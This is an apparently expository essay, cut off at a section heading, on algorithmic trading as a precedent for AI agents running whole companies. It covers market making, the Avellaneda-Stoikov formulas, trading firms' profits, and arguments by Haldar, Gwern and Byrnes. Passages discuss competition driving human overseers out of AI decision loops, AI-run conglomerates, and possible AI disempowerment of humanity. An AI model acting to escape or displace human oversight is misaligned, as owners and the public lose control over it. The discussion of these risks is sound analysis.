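# Algorithmic trading as a precedent for autonomous economic agents, and why its objectives do not carry over to running an industry

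## How trading algorithms work and what they are told to maximise

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets, deciding when to trade, at what price and in what quantity, without a person approving each order. Such programs have traded on stock markets for decades, often at a profit, so some writers take them as early proof that a machine can run a business.

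The proposed business would answer to an autonomous executive, an AI agent that makes a chief executive's decisions, including investment, pricing and hiring. An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps without a person directing each one. Most trading programs are much narrower. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) sorts financial automation into three generations (rule-following algorithms, machine learning and agents) by how much of the work the machine takes over.

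Whether the record of the narrow programs carries over to a whole company depends on what their owners ask them to do. A system's objective is the quantity its builders have told it to maximise. The horizon is the time between making a decision and learning its result. Attribution means working out how much of a result a particular decision or decision-maker caused.

### From order routing to high-frequency firms

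Traders used computers to send orders long before they used them to decide what to buy or sell. The online timeline *High-Frequency Trading* begins in 1969 with Instinet, a network on which institutions could trade large blocks of shares without an exchange floor. Nasdaq, an electronic market, followed in 1971. From 1976 the New York Stock Exchange's Designated Order Turnaround system sent small orders electronically to the floor, where a person still completed the trade.

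In December 1984 Nasdaq removed that person for small orders by introducing its Small Order Execution System, which automatically traded up to 1,000 shares at the prices that market makers had posted, at first in 25 stocks. A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. After the crash of October 1987 Nasdaq made the system compulsory for market makers. Those who were slow to change a price now had to honour it, and day traders learned to look for out-of-date prices to trade against. Much of the engineering in a modern trading firm exists to avoid losing money on out-of-date prices.

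American exchanges moved to decimal prices in 2001, which cut the smallest price step in most shares to a cent and favoured firms that could trade in large volumes at low cost. High-frequency trading grew out of this change. It is a form of algorithmic trading in which firms hold positions for seconds or less and usually end the day owning little or nothing. It was already large by 2009. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a sample of 120 Nasdaq stocks from 2009, high-frequency firms accepted someone else's posted price in 33% of volume on average and had posted the price themselves in 25%. The two figures overlap because these firms also trade with each other.

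Estimates of high-frequency traders' share of the market depend on how they are defined. The European regulator ESMA estimated their share at 24% or 43% of the value traded, depending on the method. Its sample was 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013, according to *ESMA* (2014), a note by the law firm CMS. The lower figure covers firms that identify themselves as high-frequency traders, while the higher one also includes banks that trade some stocks in the same way. By the broader definition, high-frequency traders sent 76% of all orders, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. For the United States today, *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (O’Connor, 2025) puts high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers at close to 45% of share volume. U.S. stock trading averaged 17.6 billion shares a day in 2025, worth $1.1 trillion,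 according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

### The order book and its two dangers

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers that nobody has yet accepted. Its entries are limit orders, which Rao (2022), in lecture slides from Stanford, describes by a price P and a size N. A buy order with P = 99.99 and N = 300 commits its sender to buy up to 300 shares at 99.99 or less. The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller asks. The spread is the gap between them, and the mid-price is the point halfway.

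A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at the best available price. A big market order uses up the shares at that price and fills the rest at worse prices, which traders call price impact.

With a best bid of 99.99 and a best ask of 100.01, the mid-price is 100.00 and the spread is two cents, or 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Most spreads are wider. In March 2026, the median spread was 7.7 basis points for stocks in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 25.5 for the smaller companies in the Russell 2000, according to the trading firm Virtu (2026).

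The order book handles only part of the market. In Britain, just 27% of share trading by value went through central order books in October 2026, according to the regulator's figures reported by Jakubowski (2026) in *FCA*. In the United States, half of all volume in July 2026 was traded off the exchanges, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). American rules tie most of those trades to the best public quotes, so the order book still sets the price for people who trade off the exchanges.

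A market maker who buys at 99.99 and sells at 100.01 earns two cents a share. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, identify two risks in this trade. One is inventory risk. Buyers and sellers do not arrive in pairs, so the market maker ends up holding shares, or owing them, while the price moves. A market maker who has bought 5,000 shares and sold 2,000 holds 3,000. A ten-cent fall in the price then costs $300, which is as much as the market maker earns by buying and selling 15,000 shares.

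The other danger is adverse selection, which means trading with someone better informed. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out the logic in 1985. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 101 or 99, with equal chances. One trader in ten knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at the toss of a coin. If the true value is 101, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it is 99, the probability is 0.45. A market maker who sees a purchase should therefore value the share at 0.55 × 101 + 0.45 × 99 = 100.10, and loses money on average by selling for less. By the same reasoning, the highest safe bid is 99.90. Even with no other costs and no profit, the market maker needs this spread of 20 cents to cover its losses to the informed traders.

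Among fast traders, having better information often just means having it earlier. When the price of an index future drops, the bids for the shares in that index are out of date for a few milliseconds, and firms race either to sell at the old prices or to cancel their own bids. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found the average race is worth just over half a tick (a tick is the smallest price step).

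Speed can therefore make trading cheaper or more expensive for everyone else, depending on which traders have it. Ibikunle and colleagues modelled American stocks from 2010 to 2023 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in high-frequency quoting was associated with spreads 28% lower, while the same rise in high-frequency taking of other people's quotes was associated with spreads 38% higher. They caution against reading these figures as sharp causal effects, though the two associations had opposite signs throughout the period.

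### One cycle, from quote to hedge

A market-making program for a share trading at 100.00 reads the exchange's data feed, estimates what the share is worth, and posts one order to buy 100 shares at 99.99 and another to sell 100 at 100.01. After that, it mostly revises those orders. When the price of a related future ticks down, for example, the program cancels both orders and reposts them lower, ideally before anyone can trade on the old ones. Quote updates make up about 95% of the events in American order books, a figure Guo and colleagues cite to show how intensively firms there adjust their prices.

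A pension fund sends a market order to sell, which trades against the program's bid. The exchange reports the trade, which traders call a fill, and the program now owns 100 shares that cost $9,999. Buying more would add to its risk and selling would remove it, so the program lowers both quotes by a cent, to $99.98 and $100.00. The new ask is the lowest in the order book, which makes a sale more likely.

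The program, or a separate one that tracks the whole firm's holdings, then hedges by selling something that tends to move with the share. For American stocks that is often SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026) calls it a primary instrument for institutional hedging and puts its trading at over $55 billion a day in early 2026. If the share usually moves 1.2% when the index moves 1%, selling about $12,000 of SPY cancels most of the effect of a general fall in the market. The hedge does not protect against bad news about the company itself. In practice a firm would seldom hedge one lot of 100 shares. It adds up its position across hundreds of stocks, where many purchases and sales offset each other, and hedges what is left.

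When a buyer takes the ask at 100.00, the program makes a cent a share, or $1 before fees. It then buys back the hedge, returns its quotes to 99.99 and 100.01, and starts again.

### The Avellaneda-Stoikov formulas

The one-cent shift in that example was arbitrary. Avellaneda and Stoikov solved the problem of how far to move the quotes after a fill and how far apart to set them, and *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats their solution as a reference point.

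Their model makes the mid-price wander at random, with no trend for anyone to predict. The rate at which a quote trades falls off exponentially with its distance δ from the mid-price, as A·e^(−kδ). The objective is to maximise the expected value of −exp(−γ(X + qS)) at a closing time T, where X is cash, q is the number of shares in hand and S is their price at that moment. In words, the dealer wants as much final wealth as possible, with a penalty for uncertainty. An approximate solution comes down to two lines:

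r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

total spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

Here s is the current mid-price, and q is the inventory, which is negative if the dealer has sold shares it must later buy back. The dealer's aversion to risk is γ (gamma), the volatility of the price is σ (sigma), in dollars over one unit of time, and the time left is T − t. The constant k measures how quickly trades become less frequent as a quote moves away from the mid-price, and ln is the natural logarithm. The reservation price, r, is the dealer's private valuation given its inventory. The dealer bids half the spread below r and asks half the spread above it.

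Holding q shares until the close exposes the dealer to a variance of q²σ²(T − t), and the objective subtracts γ/2 times that variance. Buying one more share raises q² by 2q + 1, and selling one changes it by 1 − 2q. The midpoint of the buying and selling prices that exactly compensate for these changes is r. The gap between those prices, γσ²(T − t), is the first part of the spread.

The rest of the spread balances profit per trade against the number of trades. A risk-neutral dealer would maximise δ·e^(−kδ), which peaks at δ = 1/k on each side. The two sides add up to 2/k, which is the value (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k) approaches as γ approaches zero.

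Suppose s = 100, q = 5, γ = 0.1, σ = 2, k = 1.5 and T − t = 1. Then r = 100 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 98.0. The spread is 0.4 + 20 × ln(1.0667), or about 1.69, so the dealer bids about 97.15 and asks about 98.85. With no inventory the quotes would have been 99.15 and 100.85, and each extra share pulls both down by 40 cents. Five shares are enough to push the ask below the mid-price. In a real book, where somebody is probably bidding more than 98.85, the formula then amounts to an order to sell at once. Late in the session the pressure eases: with a tenth of the time left, the same five shares give quotes of about 99.13 and 100.47, because less can happen to the price before the close. (The spreads are illustrative. At 169 basis points, the one in the example is some twenty times Virtu's median for large stocks.)

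Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the formulas on 1,000 simulated sessions for each of three values of γ. They compared the results with those of a program that had the same average spread but always centred its quotes on the mid-price, regardless of its inventory.

| Risk aversion γ | Average spread | Profit with the formulas (standard deviation) | Profit with centred quotes (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
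| 0.01 | 1.35 | 68.6 (8.7) | 68.8 (12.8) |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 65.0 (6.6) | 68.4 (12.7) |
| 1 | 3.02 | 31.4 (5.0) | 44.0 (11.0) |

At γ = 0.1, the formulas produced 5% less profit, with roughly half the variability. At γ = 1, they produced over a quarter less profit. A firm can't determine from market data which trade-off to prefer, so its owners have to choose γ. The program can then calculate the rest.

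The profit is the sum of many small gains. In the simulations, where A = 140, a quote 0.745 from the mid-price trades about 46 times a session. At 0.745 per trade, two such quotes earn a total of 68, which is nearly all of the centred program's profit.

The model leaves out adverse selection, since its price moves randomly regardless of who has just traded. *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011) mentions later models that include it. One paper in that line of work, *Buy Low Sell High*, warns that fast traders who don't account for adverse selection are very likely to be driven out of the market.

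### Scoring an order

A firm checks whether informed traders are picking off its quotes by looking at how the price moved after each fill. The markout is the difference between the fill price and the mid-price a fixed interval later, counted as a gain if it favours the trader. For example, a program that buys 100 shares at $99.99 when the mid-price is $100.00 appears to gain $1. If the mid-price is $99.98 a second later, the shares are worth $9,998, which is $1 less than the program paid, so the markout is −$1. The program gained one cent a share from the spread but lost two cents a share when the price fell.

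Researchers can choose the interval, and Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to 42.5 million orders on the Shenzhen exchange at intervals from 100 milliseconds to ten minutes. They single out traders whose orders were priced exactly at the best quote on the other side of the book, which requires up-to-the-millisecond data when quotes change several times a second. Across the whole range of intervals, the price tended to move in those traders' favour, so whoever had posted the quote on the other side was, on average, selling just before a rise or buying just before a fall.

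One markout is weak evidence, because the price of an active share moves by a cent or two every second. But the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so averaging over a thousand independent fills cuts it by a factor of about 32. A firm with that many fills can sort them by exchange, hour or program version, find the groups that lose money and stop quoting in those conditions. Attribution in trading works largely by averaging over near-identical decisions.

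The usual score for a whole strategy is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, usually stated per year. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a daily ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6. Doubling every position doubles both the return above the risk-free rate and its standard deviation, so a trader cannot improve the ratio just by betting more.

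A program can also learn from a score of this kind directly. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained programs to trade three cryptocurrencies by the hour. The basic reward was the next hour's return on the position, less the cost of changing it, divided by recent volatility, with a further penalty for holding anything during a crash. They made one program behave like a market manipulator by adding a bonus for trading often. Two others stopped trading altogether because of a heavy penalty on volatility, which the researchers treat as a failure of the set-up rather than prudence. The score is also noisy over short periods. Measured over seven days at a time, every program's annualised Sharpe ratio swung between roughly −20 and +20.

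### Slower algorithms

Some trading algorithms, called execution algorithms, carry out decisions that a fund manager has already made, such as buying 100,000 shares today, and are designed to keep the cost low. Suppose each 10,000 shares in an order raise the price of the whole order by one cent a share, and the price recovers before the next order. A single order for 100,000 shares then costs an extra ten cents a share, or $10,000, while ten orders of 10,000 cost an extra one cent a share, or $1,000 in total. Under these assumptions, the extra cost of an order rises with the square of its size, so equal orders are the cheapest way to split the purchase into a given number of orders.

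In real markets, part of the impact does not fade, other traders may spot the pattern, and waiting exposes the buyer to a rise in the price. Common programs spread the slices evenly over the day or in proportion to the expected volume in each half hour. O’Connor reports that traders relied more on such schedules in the volatile conditions of 2025.

The slicing shows up in trade statistics. The average off-exchange trade in the United States fell to a record low of 156.6 shares in April 2026, according to Liquidnet. *Retail Trading Insights*, from the American exchange MEMX, reports that trades in odd lots (usually fewer than 100 shares) rose from 57% of all trades in January 2023 to 66% in August 2025. It notes that professionals' algorithms often trade in such lots. Rising share prices account for some of the increase, since the same sum buys fewer shares.

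The manager usually judges the result by the shortfall, the gap between the average price paid and the mid-price when the decision was made. If the mid-price was $50.00 and the fund paid $50.06 on average, the shortfall on 100,000 shares is $6,000. The shortfall is known within a day, but it is harder to interpret than a markout. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the order, and on any one day general market news may move the price more than the algorithm does. Brokers therefore compare algorithms over hundreds or thousands of orders.

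Other programs hold positions for days or months. A trend-following fund may buy oil futures because the price has risen for half a year, and keep them until the trend turns. It can value its holdings at every close, so its profit to date is always clear. It takes far longer to establish whether the strategy is any good. If returns are independent from one day to the next, the number of standard errors by which the average return exceeds zero is about the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a ratio of 10 reaches two standard errors in ten trading days, but one with a ratio of 1 takes four years, and by then the market the fund's designers studied may have changed.

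Even within trading, "short-horizon" is a matter of degree. It takes about a second to judge a market maker's fill, a day to judge an execution algorithm, and several years to judge a slow fund with confidence.

### What makes the objective easy to use

The case for trading as a precedent rests mainly on the fast end of that range, where results come quickly and decisions repeat. A firm that changes its market-making program at the opening can find out by midday whether the change is losing money. It also has an enormous number of cases to learn from. *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (Basar, 2026) reports that the New York Stock Exchange recently processed over a trillion messages in one day, for the third time in its history. Most messages are routine revisions of a quote, so a firm can try two settings side by side and compare them on thousands of nearly identical occasions.

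Prices are also public, so nobody inside the firm has to estimate what 100 shares are worth, and managers cannot dispute the figure. But some traders see the market in more detail than others. Guo and colleagues write that ordinary investors in Shenzhen see a snapshot of the order book every three to six seconds, while fast firms rebuild it message by message.

A trader can also close a position, which turns an estimated profit into cash and ends the exposure. In a crash, this may be impossible for a while. In mainland China, the rules impose a delay even in normal conditions: an investor who buys a share generally cannot resell it until the next trading day. A market maker there has to hold newly bought shares overnight, which ties up capital. Guo and colleagues conclude that fast firms in China lean towards betting on the direction of the price and away from continuous quoting. Their programs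 and speed are much the same as elsewhere, but the one-day delay is enough to make classic market making unattractive.

Finally, a firm can trace its trading profit to single orders. Each fill has a time, a price and a size, and the firm's records tie it to the version of the program that sent the order. The firm cannot do the same for costs shared by all orders, such as data feeds, computers beside the exchange and engineers' salaries. Markouts exclude these costs, so a firm can have a positive average markout and still lose money over the year.

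## Two arguments that machines could run whole companies

People who expect machines to run whole companies give two arguments. Some point to trading firms, where software already makes most of the decisions that earn money, and expect the same to happen later in businesses with harder goals. Others argue that if a human brain can run a company, a capable enough machine could too. This second argument does not depend on the precedent of algorithmic trading.

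### The automatic corporation

In *The Automatic Corporation*, the programmer Vivek Haldar treats a company as a feedback loop that processes information. The company proposes products, sells them, learns from how they do and adjusts, to maximise something, typically profit. Haldar asks why software couldn't carry out every step. He thought most of the steps were already within reach for a web application, but programs still lacked a standard way to order and move physical goods.

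Trading is his main evidence that such a company can exist. He writes that high-frequency firms are "already pure software, mostly beyond human control or comprehension", and points to the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour. He also counts FedEx and Walmart as partial cases, because their staff largely follow a logistics system's instructions.

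Haldar expects automated companies to have an advantage that grows with size. He says the output of ordinary companies rises only with the number of employees to the power of four fifths. By that rule, a company with ten times as many people produces about 6.3 times as much, so output per person falls by 37%. He suspects the cause is how little information one person can handle. Managers at the top don't know what customers are complaining about, and people lower down can't tell how their own work affects profit. Software could use both kinds of information at once, so he thinks an automated company might become more productive per unit as it grows. He offers no data from automated firms to support this hypothesis.

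He also answers the objection that a system improving by small steps can get stuck with a product that no small change would improve, and so never invent anything new. He replies that a groundbreaking product looks just like a random new idea at the start, so the software could spend part of its budget on random new ideas. This is a weak account of invention, because bad ideas vastly outnumber good ones and each trial costs money. It is most plausible for web pages, where trials are cheap.

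Automation would begin in narrow fields, where the product range and the goal are fairly simple, and then "gradually move upmarket". The chief executive would become an engineer who fixes bugs, watches dashboards and eventually leaves the system to run by itself. Until software could do everything, the company would break the remaining human work into tiny tasks and send them to a crowd of freelancers.

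The essay ends by forecasting "a smattering of small automatic corporations by the end of the decade". Haldar's list of his posts dates the essay to 2014, so the deadline was the end of 2019 or, on a strict count, 2020. The forecast seems to have been wrong, at least for companies with nobody in them. In March 2026, the business professor Jerry Davis (2026) still wrote in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that we "could soon see" companies without employees. Davis thinks such companies are coming and wants governments to prepare, so he has no reason to play down their progress. Trials did put AI agents in charge of companies in 2026, well after the deadline.

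The intermediate step has held up better. Davis reports that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, and that on such platforms algorithms handle these workers' hiring, evaluation, pay and firing. He also describes many online retailers as little more than a web page that takes orders, passes them to suppliers and collects payment. Haldar never said how much human work would disqualify a company, so someone could count those shops as automatic corporations and call the forecast correct.

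### Why competition might remove people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that if software can run a company, competition will push the owners to let it, even if they would prefer to keep a person in charge. The essay defines a tool AI as one that works out the best action and shows it to a person, and an agent AI as one that also carries out the action. Some people had proposed building only tool AIs as a safety measure, but Gwern argues that agent AIs will beat them commercially.

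One argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one step gets faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, removing the person makes the process at most 1/(1 − h) times as fast. Gwern applies this to a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay. While the overseer stays, no improvement to the software can make the program more than twice as fast, which is a crippling disadvantage when competing on speed.

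With realistic numbers the handicap is far worse. If a person takes half a second to approve each order from a program that reacts in 10 microseconds, removing the person would make the process about 50,000 times faster. But if a company takes a year to plan and approve an investment, and its board accounts for two weeks of that, removing the board would make the process only 4% faster. In slow businesses, the case for removing people has to rest mostly on something other than speed.

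Gwern's other grounds are cost and human error. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later left most of the play to the computer and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, by this account, players increasingly lost through their own errors, even misclicks. People who only supervise also lose the skill to judge the work. Chess players learn the result within hours, so it soon became obvious that the human was the weaker partner, but it would take much longer to establish that about a chief executive.

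The essay's other main claim is that agents will be more intelligent than tools that only advise, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A program that sets a shop's prices can try a higher price and see what happens, whereas a tool has to wait for somebody else to try it. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always decline to act and just give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments.

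Gwern also recognizes that removing people carries risks. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in August 2012 because of faulty software. Gwern did not find this very surprising, because no high-frequency firm could keep many people in its loop and stay profitable, so nobody could find the fault and step in quickly. Gwern also concedes that regulation, unusual situations, and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the commercial pressure to adopt them will persist.

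### Trading as a picture of a faster economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, use trading for a different purpose in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect AI agents to trade and negotiate with each other on a large scale, in what they call a sandbox economy. Their main concern is how far trouble inside it could spread to everyone else. They cite high-frequency trading because it is an existing market that moves faster than people can react.

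Tomašev and colleagues treat the flash crash as a "critical cautionary tale" of how fast programs that respond to each other can produce results none of their owners intended. They also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle for their users at ever greater speed. This could widen inequality, since early studies suggest that the more capable assistant gets the better deal. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards in place beforehand because people couldn't supervise such exchanges in real time.

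Tomašev and colleagues call trading algorithms "far simpler" than the agents they have in mind, and their comparison is about how programs affect one another, not whether one program could run a firm. Haldar cites the crash as a sign of how far automation had already gone, while they see it as a reason to design these markets carefully.

The fastest trading programs are simple partly because they have to be fast. A large model takes too long to run when rivals respond in microseconds. A firm can use one in the background to adjust its trading program's settings, but the program that sends the orders has to stay small. High-frequency trading is therefore good evidence that firms will delegate decisions to software, but weaker evidence about what kind of software could run a business.

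### What trading firms have earned

The trading argument also needs the programs to make money, and some have done so very consistently. Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), filed as the market maker prepared to sell shares to the public, shows one losing day in 1,278 trading days from January 2009 to February 2014. On every other day the firm made at least $500,000, after exchange and brokerage fees but before salaries and other overheads. The single losing day caused a stir, according to Fortune (2015). Virtu postponed the sale after Michael Lewis questioned in his book *Flash Boys* whether markets were rigged in favour of fast traders, and tried again a year later.

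In the first quarter of 2014, Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, and 49.6% of them were not profitable. If every trade won or lost the same amount, independently of the rest, winning trades would outnumber losing ones on average by 0.8% of 3.2 million, or 25,600 a day. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 3.2 million, about 1,800, so a losing day would have to be 14 standard deviations below the average and would practically never happen.

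Real trades differ in size and often lose money at the same time, which narrows the margin between an average day and a loss. The bars in Virtu Financial's chart of daily results imply an average of about $1.56 million and a standard deviation of about $0.5 million, so the average day was only about three standard deviations above zero. If daily results followed a bell curve, about one day in a thousand would lose money, which is close to what the firm reported. The annual Sharpe ratio works out to nearly 50, before overheads.

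Virtu had 151 employees at the end of 2013, so it was not quite "pure software". Its revenue that year was $664.5 million, or $4.4 million per employee.

Few firms do nearly as well. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) uses a regulator's records to track 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish shares. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), an earlier paper by three of the same four researchers, covers 85 firms that traded a futures contract on the S&P 500.

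| | S&P 500 future, 2010–2012 | Swedish shares, 2010–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency firms | 85 | 16 |
| Sharpe ratio of the median firm | 4.3 | 1.61 |
| Sharpe ratio at the 90th percentile | 12.68 | 11.1 |
| Trading needed to be included | Median of over 5,000 contracts a day, with at least 10 active days a month | 10 million kronor a day on at least 50 days |

The S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.31 in the earlier study, so the median firm in either market did far better for the risk it took than someone who simply held shares. But these ratios are based on trading revenue, before the costs of computers, data and staff. The median firm in Sweden took in only 6,990 kronor (about $900) a day from the 25 shares, too little to pay for much engineering, though all 16 firms also traded in other countries. The firm at the 90th percentile took in nearly nine times as much.

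Baron and colleagues found that a firm's revenue depended on how its speed ranked against its rivals', not on its absolute speed. Over the five years, the reaction time of the quickest firm in Sweden fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. Firms also traded more each year but earned less per krona traded, so revenue per firm stayed roughly level. The researchers suggest that the firms were competing for the same number of opportunities. This does not look like the company Haldar describes, which gets better as it grows.

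According to Baron and colleagues, high-frequency firms that mostly took other traders' quotes made about 44% of their short-term gains in S&P 500 futures in August 2010 at the expense of other high-frequency firms. A trading program can therefore profit by beating a slightly slower one to the same price, which is a much narrower skill than running a business well.

The Medallion fund shows that automated trading can also stay profitable for decades. It has traded since 1988 and belongs to Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return up to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Medallion publishes no accounts, so outsiders rely on such reporting. The fund bets on the direction of prices and can hold a position for days, so its business goes beyond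 that of a market maker like Virtu.

Thirty years of such returns cannot be luck, and they span several crashes and great changes in how markets work. But Renaissance's researchers kept revising the models throughout, so the returns came from a firm of scientists using very good programs rather than from a program running on its own. Renaissance has also kept Medallion small and closed it to outside investors, because its strategies can absorb only so much money. The funds it sells to outsiders hold their positions for longer and have done far less well. In 2020 they lost money while Medallion gained. Even at Renaissance, good results on short trades did not carry over to longer ones.

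### The firms that left no record

All of this evidence comes from firms that survived. Virtu published its daily results because it wanted to sell shares, and a firm that had lost money on half its days would have had no reason to publish them. Academic studies have a milder form of the same problem because they only count firms that trade above a certain amount.

In Sweden, 25 firms described themselves as high-frequency traders, and nine of them traded too little to be included in the sample. Those nine accounted for only 0.13% of high-frequency volume, so leaving them out hardly affects a description of the market. But they were more than a third of the firms, so leaving them out could greatly distort an estimate of how often such firms succeed. Some of the nine may have done well in other countries and others may have failed, and nobody has counted the people who wrote a trading program,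 lost their savings and stopped.

The two studies do show some failures, because they follow newcomers. In S&P 500 futures, established firms that mostly took other people's quotes earned about 0.67% a day on their assumed capital, while newcomers of the same type lost about 0.08% a day in their first month. These newcomers were also 1.86 percentage points more likely than established firms to leave the market on any given day, or roughly one extra departure for every three entrants over 21 trading days. Baron and colleagues found no such handicap among newcomers that mainly posted quotes. In Sweden, firms new to a share were 1.4 percentage points more likely to stop trading it on any given day.

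Luck does not explain the best firms' results, even allowing for survivorship. If a thousand firms with no skill traded for a year, their Sharpe ratios would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, and the highest would be a little over 3. A lucky firm could therefore easily match the Swedish median of 1.61 for a year, but luck could not produce ratios of 11 over several years, or Virtu's record. Results also persisted from month to month, with Baron and colleagues reporting a coefficient of 0.76 between a firm's Sharpe ratio in one month and the next, where 1 would mean perfect persistence. But because failed firms are missing from the data, these results don't show how likely a new entrant is to succeed.

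A good record also does not rule out a future disaster. Virtu had no catastrophic day in about five years, but a firm that suffered one at random every two years, on average, would still have an 8% chance of going five years without one. The filing describes one precaution, a system that freezes any strategy whose revenues fall outside set limits, even though this may cost the firm some profit in volatile markets. The daily results cannot show how well this system would handle a fault like Knight Capital's.

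### An executive that handles the unforeseen

In a 2026 argument, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks people whether they expect AIs to end up founding and running almost all companies, then works through the reasons they give for saying no. His argument does not involve trading.

People often doubt that AI could run companies because they think the best humans will always do it better than language models. Byrnes agrees about language models but thinks the objection is beside the point, because he expects other, more powerful kinds of AI. He argues that these are possible because human brains already run companies, so nothing in physics rules it out. This argument shows that such a machine could exist, but not when or how it could be built.

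Byrnes argues that running a company takes considerable skill, which other people doubt. As an example, Byrnes gives Jeff Bezos, who built Amazon by deciding whom to hire and fire, what to delegate, what to approve and what to tell investors, and did it far better than most people would have. If people differ this much, Byrnes sees no reason to think that the best of them are near the limit. A machine could think faster, remember more and give its business 240 hours of attention a day. Even a machine only as good as Bezos would transform the economy, since its owners could run as many copies as they had chips for.

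A reader objected that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that employers will automate each task only where a machine costs less than the wage. Byrnes replied that this misses what makes a founder valuable, which is the ability to work out how to do things that nobody has done before. In 1994 nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Amazon and others had not yet invented it. Automating every task that Bezos had ever performed would not have automated that ability.

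An executive with that ability would not need its goal written as a formula. The owners of a market-making program have to choose a number for their aversion to risk before the program can set quotes. A board tells a new chief executive something like "expand in Asia, but don't bet the company on it", and relies on that person's judgement for everything the instruction leaves out. The board could brief a machine of the kind Byrnes describes in the same way. But it would be relying on the machine to care about what the words meant, and a machine can be very good at business without caring about that.

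Byrnes thinks experience is less of an obstacle than it seems. Thousands of copies could each try to found and run a company and regularly merge what they had learned, so the system would gain a thousand careers' worth of practice in much less time than a thousand careers would take. He adds that the copies would be less efficient than this suggests, because some lessons build on others and have to be learned in order. A thousand copies can test a thousand ways to launch a product this month, but they would have to wait five years to learn whether the customers stayed loyal that long.

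Byrnes doubts that either law or preference would keep people in charge. A company could comply with a ban by hiring a human to sign the papers while AIs made the decisions. Many owners might prefer to stay in control and ask an AI only for advice, but AIs would still end up running companies if just one person chose to launch 100,000 businesses at once. He imagines the result as "Everything, Inc.", a conglomerate whose AIs build solar cells in the desert, run biology laboratories and buy land for petrol stations. It spends its profits on more chips.

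Another reader thinks Byrnes underrates today's language models. This reader argues that AI systems now forecast events about as well as skilled people, and could replace a whole management hierarchy even if they could not replace its best member. Human hierarchies lose information because managers protect their own interests, and AI managers could avoid that loss. They would be like a computer opponent in a strategy game that plans poorly but can direct every unit on the map at once. This argument is close to Haldar's point about information. The reader accepts that a very good human chief executive with AI managers would outperform AI managers alone for a long time.

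Byrnes does not, however, expect a world of AI-run companies. He thinks that either governments will impose a permanent worldwide ban on further AI research before any AI becomes a competent chief executive, or AIs will kill or permanently disempower humanity and then have no use for companies as we know them. He considers the second outcome much more likely. He raises the question of AI-run companies to get people to see that humans may not stay in charge of the future, and to argue against the comfortable assumption that AI will remain an adviser.

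### What the two arguments share

Both arguments rely on competition. Gwern's trading firm loses money if it waits for a slow overseer, and Byrnes's owner launches 100,000 businesses. In each case, whoever hands more decisions to software makes more money. Both arguments also treat limited human attention as a large part of what holds companies back. In both, competition leads to automation only if the software's decisions are good enough, or cheap enough, to make up for its mistakes.

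Haldar and Byrnes disagree about what the software must be able to do. In Haldar's argument, a company needs a goal that a program can maximise, so automation starts in businesses with simple goals and has to spread gradually to the rest. The software executive in Byrnes's argument can handle a vague goal from the start, so it could begin with a steelmaker as readily as with a website.

Haldar's argument uses trading as evidence, so it is weaker if trading is a special case. If a steel company's profits arrive too slowly and have too many entangled causes to guide a program as trading profits do, the move upmarket that Haldar describes may stop long before it reaches heavy industry. Byrnes's argument doesn't rely on trading, so it would not be affected. But it has no record of profits to support it, and it depends on a kind of AI that Byrnes himself thinks nobody has built yet.

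## The argument that a trading objective does not fit heavy industry

Sceptics think the automatic companies Haldar expects would stop spreading before they reached heavy industries such as steel, chemicals and cement, which depend on large, costly and long-lived plant. A steelmaker wants profit as much as a trading firm does, but its profit comes years after the decisions that produce it, depends on facts about one plant and one market, and has too many causes for anyone to say what a single decision earned.

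### What steel executives decide

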